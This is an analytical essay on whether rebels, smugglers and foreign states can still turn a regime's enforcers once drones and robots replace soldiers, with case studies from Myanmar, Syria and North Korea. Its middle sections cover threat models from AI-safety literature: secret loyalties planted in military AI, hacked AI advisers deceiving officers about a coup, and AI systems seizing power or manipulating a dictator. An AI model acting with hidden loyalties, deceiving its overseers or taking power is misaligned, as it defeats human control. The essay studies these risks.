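# Who can turn a state's enforcers when soldiers and police give way to machines

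## How outsiders turn soldiers and police, and what changes with machines

Governments enforce their decisions through soldiers who hold territory, police officers who make arrests and break up crowds, and border guards who decide who and what gets across. Anyone who carries out a state's coercion is an enforcer. The word also covers machine enforcers, which are automated systems that do work soldiers, police or guards used to do, such as an armed drone or a network of cameras that recognises faces.

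Opponents of a government have always been able to try turning its enforcers instead of fighting them. Turning an enforcer means getting them to inform, stand aside, hand over a weapon or serve the other side. A smuggler might pay a customs officer to wave a lorry through, or a rebel commander might promise a besieged garrison safe passage if it leaves its guns behind. Turning is one source of outside leverage, the ability of actors beyond a regime's control to change its behaviour or threaten its survival. These outsiders can be domestic, such as an underground movement in the capital, or foreign, such as a great power on another continent.

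### Why rulers depend on people

Even totalitarian states need people to staff their security forces, as Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a paper on how AI could erode human influence over institutions step by step. That dependence on people limits what a government can do. If it antagonises its forces too much, or does too much harm to the part of the population they come from, they can overthrow it or stay in barracks while somebody else does. Whole organisations and individual officers can also refuse particular orders.

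Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a study of how a small group could use AI to seize a state, examines the same dependence on soldiers from the plotter's side. Anyone who stages a coup today has to convince some soldiers to cooperate, but a few battalions have been enough where the plotters could keep the rest of the army from intervening. This suggests that an outsider, too, may need to turn only a modest number of enforcers in the right places.

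Both works deal mainly with rulers, citizens and plotters close to power, so extending their argument to outsiders requires a small inference. Enforcers work for pay, so an outsider can offer them more. They also want to survive the conflict and stay out of prison afterwards, and a rebel movement that seems likely to win can promise them that when the regime no longer can. Most of them also need to believe that the job is right, or at least normal, and a sermon or the sight of a cousin in the crowd may weaken that belief. In practice these pressures interact, since a soldier who expects to die has little reason to accept a cash offer.

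Some rulers reduced their dependence on the population long before AI. Kulveit and colleagues cite "rentier states", which live on oil or similar income and so rely less on their citizens' taxes. Such a state can spend its revenue on keeping the army loyal, but it has to keep paying soldiers who could in principle sell their loyalty to someone else.

Outsiders could not bribe machine enforcers as they can soldiers and police. Kulveit and colleagues write that AI systems do not build independent power bases, engage in corruption or challenge authority out of personal conviction, provided that the state controls them successfully. Forethought goes further and expects that advanced AI could make it feasible to replace soldiers and officials with systems loyal to a single person. Ukraine's experience already shows some of the appeal. The Jerusalem Post's *Behind the killer robots of Ukraine's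 new warfare 'revolution'* includes a remark that ground robots need no food, water or logs for shelters, and that "we don't need to feel for them". Outsiders trying to turn a human army rely heavily on hunger, fear and the sympathy of comrades.

A ruler may want such machines even without fearing mutiny. Forethought expects military competition to drive much of the adoption, and a crisis could speed it up, with fewer safeguards. Cost may matter too. The study cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to run, which could fall below $1 with mass production. The lower figure is a projection, and Forethought concedes that robots would need significant technical progress to match people at all physical tasks.

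### What an outsider gets from a turned enforcer

What a person can give to the other side has a rough counterpart in a machine.

| From a person | For example | From a machine |
|---|---|---|
| Information | An officer passes on patrol times or the names of informers | Leaked data, such as camera images or flight logs |
| Inaction | A guard looks away, or a unit stays in barracks | Shutdown at the moment the regime needs the system |
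| A surrendered weapon | A garrison leaves its rifles behind | Capture of a machine in working order |
| Service to the other side | A unit changes sides and fights | Redirected commands, so that the machine carries out the intruder's orders |

The parallel between soldiers and machines is loosest for inaction. An intruder who has gained control of a drone fleet can order it to land, which counts as turning it. Someone who jams the fleet's radio signal, cuts its power or shoots a drone down is only disabling it, which means stopping a machine from working without gaining its data or control of it. The difference may not matter to a crowd trying to cross a square. It matters a good deal to a rebel army, because a jammed drone weakens the regime but doesn't add to the rebels' strength the way a defecting garrison does.

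A soldier may also desert or leak a document on his own initiative, without any outsider having approached him. A machine helps its owner's enemies only if somebody breaks into it, seizes it or builds it to do so. Designers could in principle give military AI a duty to refuse illegal orders, and Forethought would like them to. As of 2025, though, Forethought described existing military systems as built only to follow instructions, with human operators responsible for keeping within the law.

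Machines could also let outsiders turn many enforcers at once. Outsiders usually have to win over people one at a time, or one unit at a time, and each new recruit may report the plot. Software can be copied, and Forethought notes that a whole AI workforce could descend from a few compromised systems, so a single success might reach thousands of machines. Forethought also sketches an attack on an automated army in which hackers disable some systems and seize others, but it judges that the military systems of 2025 were not autonomous or widespread enough for hackers to carry out a coup.

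### Where a machine force is open to turning

A drone over a street is the visible end of a longer chain, and an outsider could try to get in at any of these points:

- The model is the trained AI software that interprets what the sensors pick up and recommends or chooses an action, so anyone who tampers with it can change how the machine behaves.
- The update channel delivers new software to machines already in the field, and whoever controls it can alter all of them together.
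- The command link carries orders out and images back, which gives an intruder the chance to listen in or to send false orders.
- The human operators fly, supervise and repair the machines, and they have the same needs and fears as other enforcers.
- The vendor is the company that builds, updates or hosts the machine or the AI model inside it, and it may keep the power to change or switch off what it has sold.

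A recent Chinese case shows several of these openings in one ordinary commercial system. In August 2026 China's Ministry of State Security, the country's civilian intelligence service, described an intrusion into a large Chinese company's platform for running its inspection drones. According to Global Times' *China’s MSS warns of foreign spy attacks targeting networked drones* (2026), users at several overseas internet addresses exploited technical flaws to get past the login, then viewed inspection records, flight logs and equipment lists. The ministry found that such break-ins commonly involve mundane weaknesses, including unpatched software and weak passwords.

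The intruders in this case got data. The ministry also warned that attackers who reach the inner workings of such a platform can issue flight commands, that eavesdroppers can intercept images and flight paths from unencrypted mobile links, and that a foreign agency could plant malicious code in the supply chain. These are warnings rather than reported events, and they come through a state newspaper from a ministry with an interest in stressing foreign espionage. The drones did inspection work and were badly protected, so a guarded military network is a harder target. How much harder depends on both sides' resources, which RAND, a US research organisation, ranks on matching five-step scales.

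Tampering with the model itself is more speculative. Forethought says an AI system has a "secret loyalty" if it appears to serve an institution but works for someone else, and it lists foreign adversaries among those who might plant one. Developers can already train AI systems to deceive their users, but in 2025 Forethought considered that deception basic and easy to discover. It thought planting a secret loyalty in a prominent system unnoticed would be very difficult, but expected more advanced AI to make this much easier.

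### How far machines have replaced people by late 2026

AI has become routine in surveillance. In *From Democracies to Autocracies*, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026) traced the history of six AI systems in use in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. The systems include Flock Safety's licence-plate readers in the United States, British vans with live facial recognition, and China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform. They found that safeguards that depended on human oversight could fail because users did not comply with them, which bears on how much the remaining people matter. Even so, an officer still has to arrest the suspect a system flags, and outsiders can try to bribe or persuade that officer.

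Police drones are spreading quickly, with people flying them. By August 2026, hundreds of US police departments had completed a necessary step toward launching drones that fly to an incident as first responders and send back pictures, according to Techdirt's *Hundreds Of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across The Country* (2026). In San Francisco, police pilots work from a central location, according to Lawrence's *NRTCCA 2026 Quick Take* (2026). In 2016, Dallas police became the first to kill a suspect with a robot, when officers decided to use one to detonate explosives during a standoff with a sniper (Har and Lauer, *San Francisco police approved to deploy ‘killer robots’*, 2022). Guariglia, of the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation, warns in *Four Things a Bill Prohibiting Weaponized Police Drones and Robots Must Do* (2026) that no laws protect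 Americans from police who enforce the law with armed drones and robots.

War has pushed the substitution further. Ukraine's DELTA combat system recorded 7,511 supply and evacuation missions by ground robots in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Meanwhile in Ukraine's *Ukraine’s ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (2026). In the units that rely on robots most, supply and evacuation make up roughly 19 of every 20 tasks, according to Farr's *Ground Robots Are a Logistics Revolution First and a Combat One Second* (2026). Amir (2026), in *'Not 300 but almost'*, describes an exception, a remotely operated robot that held a front-line position for 45 days. The commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps plans to replace about a third of his front-line fighters with robots by the end of the year, InternetUA's *50 тисяч місій за пів року* (2026) reports. Ukraine is defending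 itself against an invasion, so its robots are evidence of what machines can do in place of soldiers, but not of how a regime would use them on its own citizens.

China has put humanoid robots into service at a crowded crossing on its border with Vietnam, in a project worth nearly $40 million. Wojciechowska (2026), in *Chińskie granice pod kontrolą robotów humanoidalnych. Czy Walker S2 zrewolucjonizuje odprawy?*, treats the project as a major commercial test of the technology. Humanoid soldiers are further off, but a Reuters investigation published in The Star, *From dance floor to war* (2026), found that Chinese military researchers were speeding up their work on humanoids and planning for eventual wartime use.

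Armed systems do not yet fully replace soldiers or police. NPR's *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'* (2026) reports that AI-assisted weapons have struck targets in Ukraine and Gaza, with people still controlling them remotely. But activists say that drones able to strike on their own have already appeared in a few conflict zones, though not widely, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Some experts told NPR that weapons able to choose and kill targets unaided were only months away, and human rights groups fear that police forces in repressive states will get them. Binding international rules are not close. The UN talks in Geneva ended on 21 November 2026 with an agreement to keep working towards a possible accord until 2028.

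For now, nearly every armed machine still depends on a person who can take a bribe or lose heart. If regimes remove most of those people and protect the machines well, the old methods of turning enforcers will work on fewer people. Who has been able to turn human enforcers, and what did it take? Who could turn machines: a rebel group, a neighbouring state, only a great power's intelligence agency, or the company that supplied them? If fewer, stronger actors could do it, does a repressive regime become safer from outside leverage, or does it come to depend on those actors?

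## Four views of where the leverage goes

Once machines do most of a regime's enforcing, the power to turn its enforcers might pass to a few strong states and companies, stay partly within reach of weak groups, or disappear. It is also possible that little would change, because bribed guards and defecting soldiers never held such regimes back very much. Few writers have addressed this question directly. Most of the arguments below come from work on related concerns, such as coups, the limits of law or the spread of democracy, so applying them to a rebel group or a smuggler takes an extra step.

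### Leverage moves up

Turning a person can be cheap. A smuggler needs one guard who is short of money, and if that guard refuses, there may be another on the next shift. Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, called humans "easily corruptible, insincere, jealous, and fickle" in a 2016 post on the international relations blog Duck of Minerva.

Machines lack those weaknesses, and an argument that leverage moves upwards follows from the contrast:

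1. Outsiders can approach human enforcers one at a time and at low cost, and some of those enforcers will have a reason to accept.
2. Machine enforcers want nothing that an outsider could offer, so turning one means breaking into it or getting help from somebody who already has access.
3. A regime can harden its machines, which means protecting them well enough to defeat ordinary criminals and hobbyist hackers.
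4. Cyber powers, the states whose agencies can mount attacks in the top two of RAND's five classes, can still break into hardened systems. Vendors may not need to break in, because they supply the software.
5. The ability to turn enforcers therefore passes from many weak outsiders to a few strong ones.

This argument is an inference from the work of different authors, none of whom draws its conclusion. The first premise is Roff's. The second follows from Kulveit and colleagues' claim that AI systems do not engage in corruption so long as the state controls them. The attack Forethought describes on an automated army becomes plausible once someone has far stronger cyber capabilities than everyone else. Forethought was thinking mainly of officials and company executives seizing power in their own country, but a foreign intelligence agency would face much the same defences.

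Forethought also gives reasons to think vendors could hold leverage. It considers the leaders of AI companies likelier than foreign adversaries to plant secret loyalties in AI systems, because they direct the systems that build the next generation. A company with a large technical lead might become the main supplier of AI for weapons development and also the only organisation with the expertise to check its products, so its customers would depend on its good faith. Forethought recommends that governments buy military AI from several independent suppliers. A dictator who did the same would reduce each supplier's power over him.

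The few actors who kept this kind of leverage could have a lot of it. Forethought warns that designers in a hurry may reuse software across most of an automated force, so that a small number of flaws would compromise most of it. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, a 2025 podcast interview, Tom Davidson, one of the study's three authors, suggested that a plotter could succeed with a tenth of the military AI systems secretly loyal to him if the other nine-tenths defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. A foreign agency that had captured a tenth of a regime's drones might manage something similar, but only if the rest stood by. Designers who expected such an attack would have good reason to build drones that wouldn't.

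The argument concerns what strong outsiders could do, not whether they would do it. A great power that can ground a dictator's drones might prefer to sell him more.

### Weak outsiders keep a way in

Someone can accept that machines can't be bribed and still doubt that they make a regime safe. Complicated software has flaws. People will go on running the machines for some time, and outsiders can still bribe or threaten insiders (the operators, engineers and contractors with authorised access). Training may also fail to make an AI system obey its owner. A weak group needs only one of these openings and can wait for one to appear.

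The legal theorist Veitch (2025) develops the point about obedience in *Algorithmic A-Legality*. Veitch uses "a-legality" for a form of power that the law can classify as neither legal nor illegal, and argues that autonomous AI is becoming such a power. Veitch expects authoritarian states to cope with it worse than democracies in the longer term, even though they watch their citizens closely and answer to no independent courts or press.

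States guide behaviour partly by threatening punishment, and authoritarian states are practised at this. They can arrest a human suspect, extract a confession and put the suspect in prison. An AI agent that acted against the regime might relocate, change or multiply, and no threat would make it comply. Rewards and appeals to virtue would work no better. Strong states draw on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which an AI agent can only simulate. Veitch concludes that "machine loyalty" is not loyalty in the human sense.

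Veitch adds that national borders do little to contain AI. Authoritarian states exploit this to undermine other governments from a distance, but it also exposes them to hacking. Many of these states justify their rule by delivering economic growth. If AI produces that growth by making workers redundant, the regime will face more disaffected citizens just as it loses control of the tools it uses to manage them.

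The historian Yuval Noah Harari reaches a similar conclusion from the history of palace politics. In the Spotmedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he points out that no democratic revolution ever toppled a Roman emperor or a Soviet premier, while their own subordinates were a constant danger to them. A ruler who gives AI systems too much power may become their puppet. An AI that learned to manipulate an American president would still have to get past Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the press and large companies, but in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate "just a single paranoid individual". According to the Deccan Herald, Harari applies this to surveillance in his book *Nexus* (2024), where he says that a system powerful enough to make resistance impossible could sometimes act against the autocrat who ordered it.

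Veitch and Harari argue that the ruler becomes less safe, but that doesn't mean a rebel becomes stronger, since a drone fleet that stops obeying its owner may not obey anyone else. Forethought considers a case of this kind, in which plotters use AI systems they wrongly believe they control to seize a state. The plotters might succeed for a while, until the systems took power for themselves, and no outsider would have gained any leverage.

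A disloyal machine gives outsiders leverage only if someone can steer its disloyalty. One way would be to corrupt the advice that reaches the people in charge. Forethought imagines officers who hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses, so that it tells everyone at once that a coup already has broad support. A rebel movement would want to do the same, but the officers in the scenario have access to the country's most advanced cyber tools. Veitch also writes of "sophisticated" hacking, which may be beyond a weak group.

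It is also unclear how much loyalty a machine needs, since a rifle fires without any sense of honour. Veitch treats a machine's lack of motive as a danger to the regime, while Roff expects it to attract dictators, because they would face no demands for more pay. Which of them is closer to the truth probably depends on the machine. Veitch's argument applies poorly to a drone that follows a pilot's commands, which resembles the rifle, and better to a system that plans for itself over weeks and makes choices that nobody reviews.

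The remaining people are a firmer basis for this view, although they may become harder to reach. A reader who commented on Roff's post imagined riot-control robots supervised remotely by people. The regime would need fewer operators than riot police. It could watch them through digital records and gather them in a few buildings, where a handful of armed loyalists could control many unarmed staff. An outsider would have fewer people to approach, at greater risk. But an operator who supervises many robots has more to offer than a policeman with one baton, so winning over one operator could be worth more.

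### No outsider keeps leverage

The case for complete escape starts from a theory by the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, which holds that a leader depends on the support of a winning coalition to stay in power. The coalition's members come from the selectorate, the larger group of people with some say in who rules. Leaders keep the coalition's support by giving it money, status and other goods.

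Roff applied this theory to autonomous weapons. Suppose a dictator could link weapons to systems that track people's movements and online activity and recognise faces or gestures. The weapons would do the work of police and militias, who need pay and might stop supporting the government's policy. The dictator could also use the weapons to frighten members of the coalition into giving the support he previously had to buy.

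In Duck of Minerva, Roff answers two objections. The first is that rulers need large bureaucracies, whose staff will want something in return. Roff accepts that this has been true so far, but replies that every system of oppression to date has relied on human beings for its violence, so past experience may not apply. The second is that terror rarely works for long because people eventually rise up. Roff replies more tentatively that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its technology and its access to free resources or foreign aid. Roff adds that even a few regimes that survived this way would attract imitators.

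Forethought extends the argument to AI that surpasses top human experts and can do physical work. With such systems, a ruler could defeat a strike by replacing the strikers, and could later replace even the allies who helped him gain power. Forethought calls this grip on power "unprecedentedly stable and unaccountable". The ruler might keep it indefinitely by leaving AI systems to pursue his goals, an outcome often called lock-in.

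On AXRP, Davidson gave an example of a limit on military rule that AI might remove. Soldiers in Ghana took power in a coup but ended up handing it back to a more democratic government after dissatisfaction spread through many parts of society. The soldiers belonged to that society and could not run the country without its cooperation. Davidson thinks sufficiently powerful AI may be able to replace the people who refuse to cooperate.

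Machines might also stop defections from spreading. Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side. A regime can survive even if its soldiers hate it, because each of them expects the others to enforce its orders. Plotters try to change that expectation by seizing a radio station and announcing that they have already won. If nobody contradicts them, soldiers can make the claim true by siding with them. Rebels and foreign powers can exploit the same mechanism by publicising a garrison's surrender. A machine that simply follows instructions would keep following them whatever other machines did. This last step is an inference from Singh's thesis, but if it is correct, outsiders could no longer turn a whole army by turning a small part of it.

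Everything so far concerns a ruler's dependence on people inside the country. To escape foreign leverage too, the ruler must build the machines at home, so that no vendor has a hold over them, and secure them against the best cyber powers in the world. Roff's argument does not show that rulers can do this, since it expects many regimes to lack the means to develop autonomous weapons and to buy them instead, openly or on the black market. A buyer may remain exposed to the seller, and a regime that survives on foreign aid must also please its patron.

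Forethought's most extreme case is a country at the frontier of AI development. In 2025 that meant the United States, and in future it might include China. Very rapid progress might make such a country so dominant that nobody outside it would be strong enough to apply pressure. Complete escape is therefore most plausible for one or two very capable states. A middling dictatorship that imports its drones looks more like a case of leverage moving up, so each view could be right about different regimes.

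In 2005, well before modern AI, the economist Bryan Caplan published a preview of a book chapter called "The Totalitarian Threat" on Econlib. He observed that the main totalitarian regimes did not last very long. The Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin's death, China loosened controls after Mao's, and military defeat ended Hitler's rule in under thirteen years. Caplan asked whether such regimes are inherently short-lived or whether this was a lucky accident.

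Caplan answers that a totalitarian state lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. While freer countries exist, the state must either expose its future leaders to outside influences, which weaken their belief, or fall dangerously behind its rivals. He concluded that the great dangers were any technology that helps to solve this succession problem and any movement towards world government. In a later post on Econlib (2008), he gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government would arise within a thousand years and last for at least a thousand more, though he admitted to a good deal of guesswork.

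Caplan's reasoning supports the case for lock-in, because AI systems that pursued a dead ruler's goals would in effect solve the problem of succession. It also points to a source of outside leverage besides bribery and hacking, since a freer neighbour can unsettle a regime by being richer and more inventive. Well-guarded drones would not remove that pressure. A ruler could escape it only if AI kept the country competitive without people who had learned from abroad, or if no rivals were left.

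### Little is lost

According to *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, totalitarian states have typically fallen to war, resistance and failed succession, a list that doesn't include bribery at checkpoints. Someone who thinks little is lost when machines replace soldiers and police would go further and argue that the leverage that matters comes from outside the country. On this view, foreign armies deter or defeat repressive regimes, sanctions and the loss of trade make them poorer, and neighbouring countries give rebels a refuge to train and recover in. A bribed border guard may save a family or let a lorryload of goods through, but the regime goes on as before. Regimes with machine enforcers would still have neighbours and need trade, so outsiders would keep their leverage.

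The research closest to this position concerns how outside pressure affected authoritarian governments after the Cold War. *International Linkage and Democratization* (Levitsky and Way, 2005) separates two influences. Western leverage is a government's vulnerability to external pressure, a narrower concept than outside leverage in general. Linkage is the density of a country's ties to the United States, the European Union and Western-led multilateral institutions. Both made authoritarian rule harder to sustain. Diplomatic pressure and conditionality (attaching political conditions to benefits such as aid) were rarely enough on their own to democratise a country, and the subtler effects of linkage contributed more consistently to democratisation.

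Way and Levitsky used the same framework to explain why the former communist countries went different ways. *Linkage, Leverage, and the Post-Communist Divide* traces much of the contrast between a relatively democratic Central and Southeastern Europe and a highly autocratic former Soviet Union to the two regions' international environments. Linkage and leverage were high in the first region and weak in the second. This account of why governments changed gives no special place to outsiders who turned individual soldiers or guards.

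Jakob Tolstrup objects that the theory neglects domestic politics. In *External Influence and Democratization* (2014), a study of Russian and European influence in Ukraine and Belarus, he argues that "gatekeeper elites" inside a country can strengthen or cut its ties with a particular outside power. Levitsky and Way concede in a 2014 reply with the same main title that such choices sometimes matter, but generally within limits set by a country's circumstances. They think leaders matter much less where linkage is very high or very low, and they warn against overstating short-term policy shifts even in Ukraine and Belarus.

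The exchange matters for automated repression because cutting foreign ties carries political risk at home. Officers with money abroad and officials with children at foreign universities may resent a ruler who closes the border, and he has to consider what they might do about it. If machines let him rule with fewer such people, he could close it at less risk. That goes beyond anything Tolstrup argues, but it shows how a technology that reduces the need for enforcers could weaken linkage too.

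The other constraints also depend partly on whether enforcers can defect. On Roff's account, a ruler stays in power by paying a coalition, and sanctions threaten him partly because they leave him less money to pay it. A ruler whose enforcers draw no salary can withstand sanctions for longer. Wars also end sooner when soldiers surrender or change sides, so an invading army may face a harder fight against machines that do neither. Kulveit and colleagues expect that a state funded by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure its citizens are represented, which would weaken any outside influence that works through those citizens. The claim that little is lost assumes that trade, sanctions and armies work more or less independently of whether enforcers can defect, and this is its most doubtful premise.

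Its evidence also comes from particular kinds of regime, such as the hybrid regimes Levitsky and Way studied, which combine authoritarian rule with real but unfair political competition. Outsiders have much less leverage over closed dictatorships with few foreign ties. A smuggler's arrangement with a border guard may matter more there, because so little else gets across the border.

### Five questions that divide the views

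These four views depend on different answers to narrower questions, and evidence already exists on several of those questions. The overall disagreement is still hard to settle because it concerns the future.

1. How much did cheap turning achieve? The view that little is lost needs the answer to be "not much", at least for the survival and behaviour of regimes. The other three give outsiders more to lose. Small bribes that moved people and goods without weakening any government would support the sceptics, while cases in which weak groups bought or talked over whole units would count against them.

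2. What does it cost to compromise a well-protected machine? If a skilled criminal gang can do it, weak outsiders keep a way in. Leverage moves up if the job takes a cyber power or a vendor. Complete escape requires a regime to defeat even the strongest attackers, and to go on defeating them for as long as it wants to rule.

3. Does AI lower that cost? A rebel group might use AI to find flaws that only a large agency could have found before. The regime can use AI to look for the same flaws and repair them, and Forethought recommends that kind of defensive use before powerful cyber capabilities spread widely. The outcome depends on who gets the better systems and how quickly each side acts on what it finds.

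4. Do cheap routes remain? An expensive break-in matters less if an outsider can bribe a technician, corrupt a supplier's employee or put the machines out of action. Disabling a few machines may be enough to get people across a border. The answer will change as regimes remove operators, so a route that works in 2026 may not last.

5. Would the new holders of leverage use it against repression? Rebels and persecuted minorities have an obvious motive to weaken a regime that threatens them. A great power may value the regime as an ally, and a vendor may value it as a customer. If neither is willing to act, the people living under the regime would be no better off than if all outside leverage had vanished. If they do act, they may demand something for themselves, such as military bases or contracts, and leave the repression alone.

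## What bribery and persuasion by rebels, smugglers and neighbours have achieved

An outsider who turns some of a regime's enforcers may weaken the regime without toppling it, and a regime that falls may be replaced by one just as brutal. It therefore helps to judge separately whether bribery and persuasion weakened regimes, toppled them or made them less repressive. Rebels in Myanmar, Gulf states that paid Syria's rebels, and smugglers on the border between North Korea and China have each tried a version of these methods.

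### Rebels: Myanmar's price list

Myanmar's army seized power in February 2021. That April, elected lawmakers and their ethnic allies set up a rival National Unity Government (NUG), which relies largely on public donations. On 7 April 2022 it published a list of rewards for anyone who brought over or sabotaged the army's most valuable equipment. In Myanmar Now's *National Unity Government offers hefty cash rewards for theft or sabotage*, the finance minister promised to pay on the day a claim came in and said maintenance crews could claim as well as pilots. Other armed groups have paid ordinary soldiers far less than the NUG offered.

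| Buyer | What the money was for | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| NUG | An aircraft or naval vessel handed over | $500,000 |
| NUG | An aircraft or naval vessel destroyed or badly damaged | $300,000 |
| NUG | A tank handed over or destroyed, or a fuel store or weapons factory destroyed | $100,000 |
| Chin National Defense Force | A soldier who defected with his weapon | about $2,700 |
| Myanmar National Democratic Alliance Army | Each soldier in a battalion that surrendered | $476 |

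In theory, the NUG could have afforded to buy the whole air force. Myanmar Now reports that the air force has 275 active aircraft. Buying all of them at the list price would have cost $137.5 million, about a fifth of the $700 million budget the NUG had announced the previous September.

The Irrawaddy's *Myanmar Regime Soldiers Tempted to Defect by NUG's Cash Offer* (2022) reports that the NUG counted 20 to 30 enquiries about the offer in the first week through a Facebook page for would-be defectors. The NUG did not say whether any came from pilots. There appears to be no later report of anyone handing over an aircraft for the money.

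Practical obstacles may explain this. In Radio Free Asia's *Rewards for jets, helicopters will test loyalty of Myanmar military*, an army captain who had defected said that fighter jets need a suitable landing strip and helicopters have a limited range. He expected soldiers to destroy machines rather than deliver them. The head of an institute run by former officers dismissed the offer as propaganda, saying that commanders monitor the members of every unit. A former private who supported the plan told Myanmar Now that nobody would dare to act on it without help. Rebels have had more success shooting aircraft down, and those they claim in *Anti-junta forces claim to have downed 7 military aircraft since coup* include an attack helicopter in 2021 and two light jets in 2023.

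The money also came too late to explain most of the defections. People's Embrace, a group that helps defectors, told Radio Free Asia in the month of the offer that nearly 3,000 soldiers had left. In 2023 the NUG's defence ministry put the total at about 3,200 members of the military and 9,000 police, according to Radio Free Asia's *Security personnel defectors face hardship in Myanmar's remote border regions*. If the two counts are comparable, only a few hundred soldiers defected in the year or so after the offer. That is hard to reconcile with some observers' view that the exodus began in earnest in April 2022. Both counts come from the side that wanted more defectors, and some of these soldiers might have left anyway. A former major wrote that as many as 1,000 a year deserted even before the coup.

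The defectors probably left out of conviction or fear, and few can have done it for the pay. One navy man who left in October 2021 was supporting a wife and four children on an NUG allowance of about $100 a month, while an army captain earned about $170. He had learned masonry and carpentry in the border villages to get by.

Rebels did turn whole units once those units were losing. In October 2023 three ethnic armies launched a joint offensive in Shan State, near the Chinese border, and took about 150 army camps. All 41 members of one battalion surrendered on 30 October. Two weeks later, according to Soe San Aung's *Another junta battalion surrenders to rebels in Myanmar's Shan state*, another battalion's commander and more than 120 troops surrendered, along with 134 family members. The rebels paid $476 per soldier, or about $57,000 in total, roughly a ninth of the NUG's price for one aircraft.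 But the cash was probably only an added incentive. A military observer blamed the surrender on a lack of reinforcements, which left the soldiers in a hopeless position with their families beside them. This fits Singh's account of coups, in which soldiers mostly side with whoever looks likely to win.

A public offer may also do damage even if nobody accepts it. Lin Htet Aung, a former captain who helps others to desert, expected the price list to spread distrust in the ranks and to make senior officers punish any infraction harshly. Secret access to a machine, by contrast, has an effect only if somebody uses it.

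The junta later adopted the same method. In July 2025 it was offering cash to rebels who surrendered with their weapons, according to The Star's *Myanmar junta offers cash rewards to anti-coup defectors*. State media did not give the amount, but claimed that 14 fighters had surrendered in two weeks. A regime with machine enforcers could still make such offers to its human opponents, who would no longer have soldiers or police to bribe in return.

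Turning soldiers and police has so far weakened Myanmar's military rulers but not removed them. In April 2026, more than five years after the coup, a soldier in the north-west defected with a rifle, 135 rounds of ammunition and two grenades. He received 5 million kyats, according to Chinland Guardian's *SSPC soldier defects to CDF-KKG with weapons* (2026), the same number of kyats that the Chin National Defense Force had paid an infantryman who deserted some years earlier. The returns in that area were modest. BNI's *CNO/CNDF pays military deserter 5 million kyats* reports that 40 soldiers and police had deserted, and that five of them had brought weapons to the group.

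### Neighbours: Gulf salaries for Syria's rebels

Saudi Arabia and Qatar had far more money than the NUG when they tried to draw soldiers away from Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad. At a meeting in Istanbul in early April 2012, Gulf states agreed to set up a fund to pay the salaries of the Free Syrian Army, the rebel force that defecting soldiers were joining. The Christian Science Monitor's *Syria 'friends' to pay salaries of rebels fighting Assad* puts the pledges made at the meeting at "millions of dollars", which included aid and equipment from the United States and Britain, and gives no separate figure for salaries.

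The plan took advantage of the Syrian pound's sharp fall since the uprising began, which had left government soldiers' wages worth much less. The Gulf states would pay rebels in dollars or euros, restoring their salaries to the pre-uprising level or raising them above it. *Saudi Arabia plans to fund Syria rebel army*, a Guardian investigation carried in Gulf News, described Saudi officials as still preparing these payments in mid-2012. But an Arab diplomat told Ahram Online that Saudi Arabia and Qatar had already been paying for months, under an agreement of 2 April. He said that besides encouraging defections, the payments were meant to bring the rebel army under control and keep extremist groups out of it.

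None of these accounts gives the number of soldiers who changed sides for a salary, and it would be hard to establish. Rifles and anti-tank missiles from Saudi Arabia and Qatar began to reach the rebels in mid-May 2012 and revived a northern rebellion that had been close to defeat weeks earlier. A soldier who defected that summer might have done so for the pay, or because he thought the rebels now had a chance.

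Assad also had foreign backers. Mike Rogers, who chaired the intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives, said in April 2012 that intelligence reports did not show a crumbling regime, and pointed to its help from Iran and Russia. Russia sent its own forces in September 2015, which SIPRI's *External support in civil wars and other armed conflicts* (2016) calls a major turning point. Gulf money had helped to keep an army in the field against Assad, but it had not bought enough of his own soldiers.

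Bashar al-Assad held on until December 2024, when rebels took Damascus less than two weeks after launching an offensive. Much of his army abandoned its posts, as Afghan government forces had done when the Taliban advanced in 2021. These collapses show how quickly a state can fall once its enforcers stop believing it will survive, a belief that machines don't have. Both took years of war to bring about, so they don't show that bribes topple regimes.

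### Smugglers: bribes on the North Korean border

A smuggler needs less from a guard than a rebel does. The guard only has to look away for a few minutes, and he can keep his post, his rifle and his place in the regime.

North Korean officials have received little or no pay since the economic crisis of the 1990s and have depended on bribes to survive. A 2024 Human Rights Watch report, based on interviews with 147 North Koreans living abroad, describes how people paid them for permission to travel without a permit, trade in unofficial markets and get lighter punishments. One trader used to hand train inspectors her identity card with money or a few packs of cigarettes hidden underneath. Traders also bribed border guards to bring in food, medicine and foreign videos from China. Escape was also common. In Hyesan, a city on the border river, people say that almost everyone has a relative who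 got out to South Korea.

The government closed this border during the Covid-19 pandemic. Human Rights Watch compared satellite images of about a quarter of it, 321 kilometres, from before and after the start of 2020. The number of guard posts along this stretch rose from 38 to 6,506, and the authorities built 482 kilometres of new fencing. In August 2020 they ordered guards to shoot anyone who entered a buffer zone along the border without permission. They also reportedly sent more than 2,000 special forces troops, partly to watch the guards and stop them taking bribes. A guard in Hyesan reportedly got three years of forced labour for helping pass two boxes of cigarettes to a Chinese trader.

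By 2023 people in touch with smuggling networks told Human Rights Watch that almost all private trade had stopped and that helping anyone escape was close to impossible. A few well-connected traders could still move packages small enough to hide on the body. The number of North Koreans reaching South Korea gives a rough measure of the change:

| Year | Arrivals in South Korea |
|---|---|
| 2011 | 2,706 |
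| 2019 | 1,047 |
| 2020 | 229 |
| 2021 | 63 |
| 2022 | 67 |
| 2023 | 196 |

Most of the recent arrivals had spent a long time in a third country first, so crossings after 2020 probably fell even further than these figures suggest. But arrivals had already dropped by about 60% between 2011 and 2019, before the new fences. Kim Jong Un tightened the border soon after he took power, and China tightened its side in 2017, when it began to enforce new United Nations sanctions.

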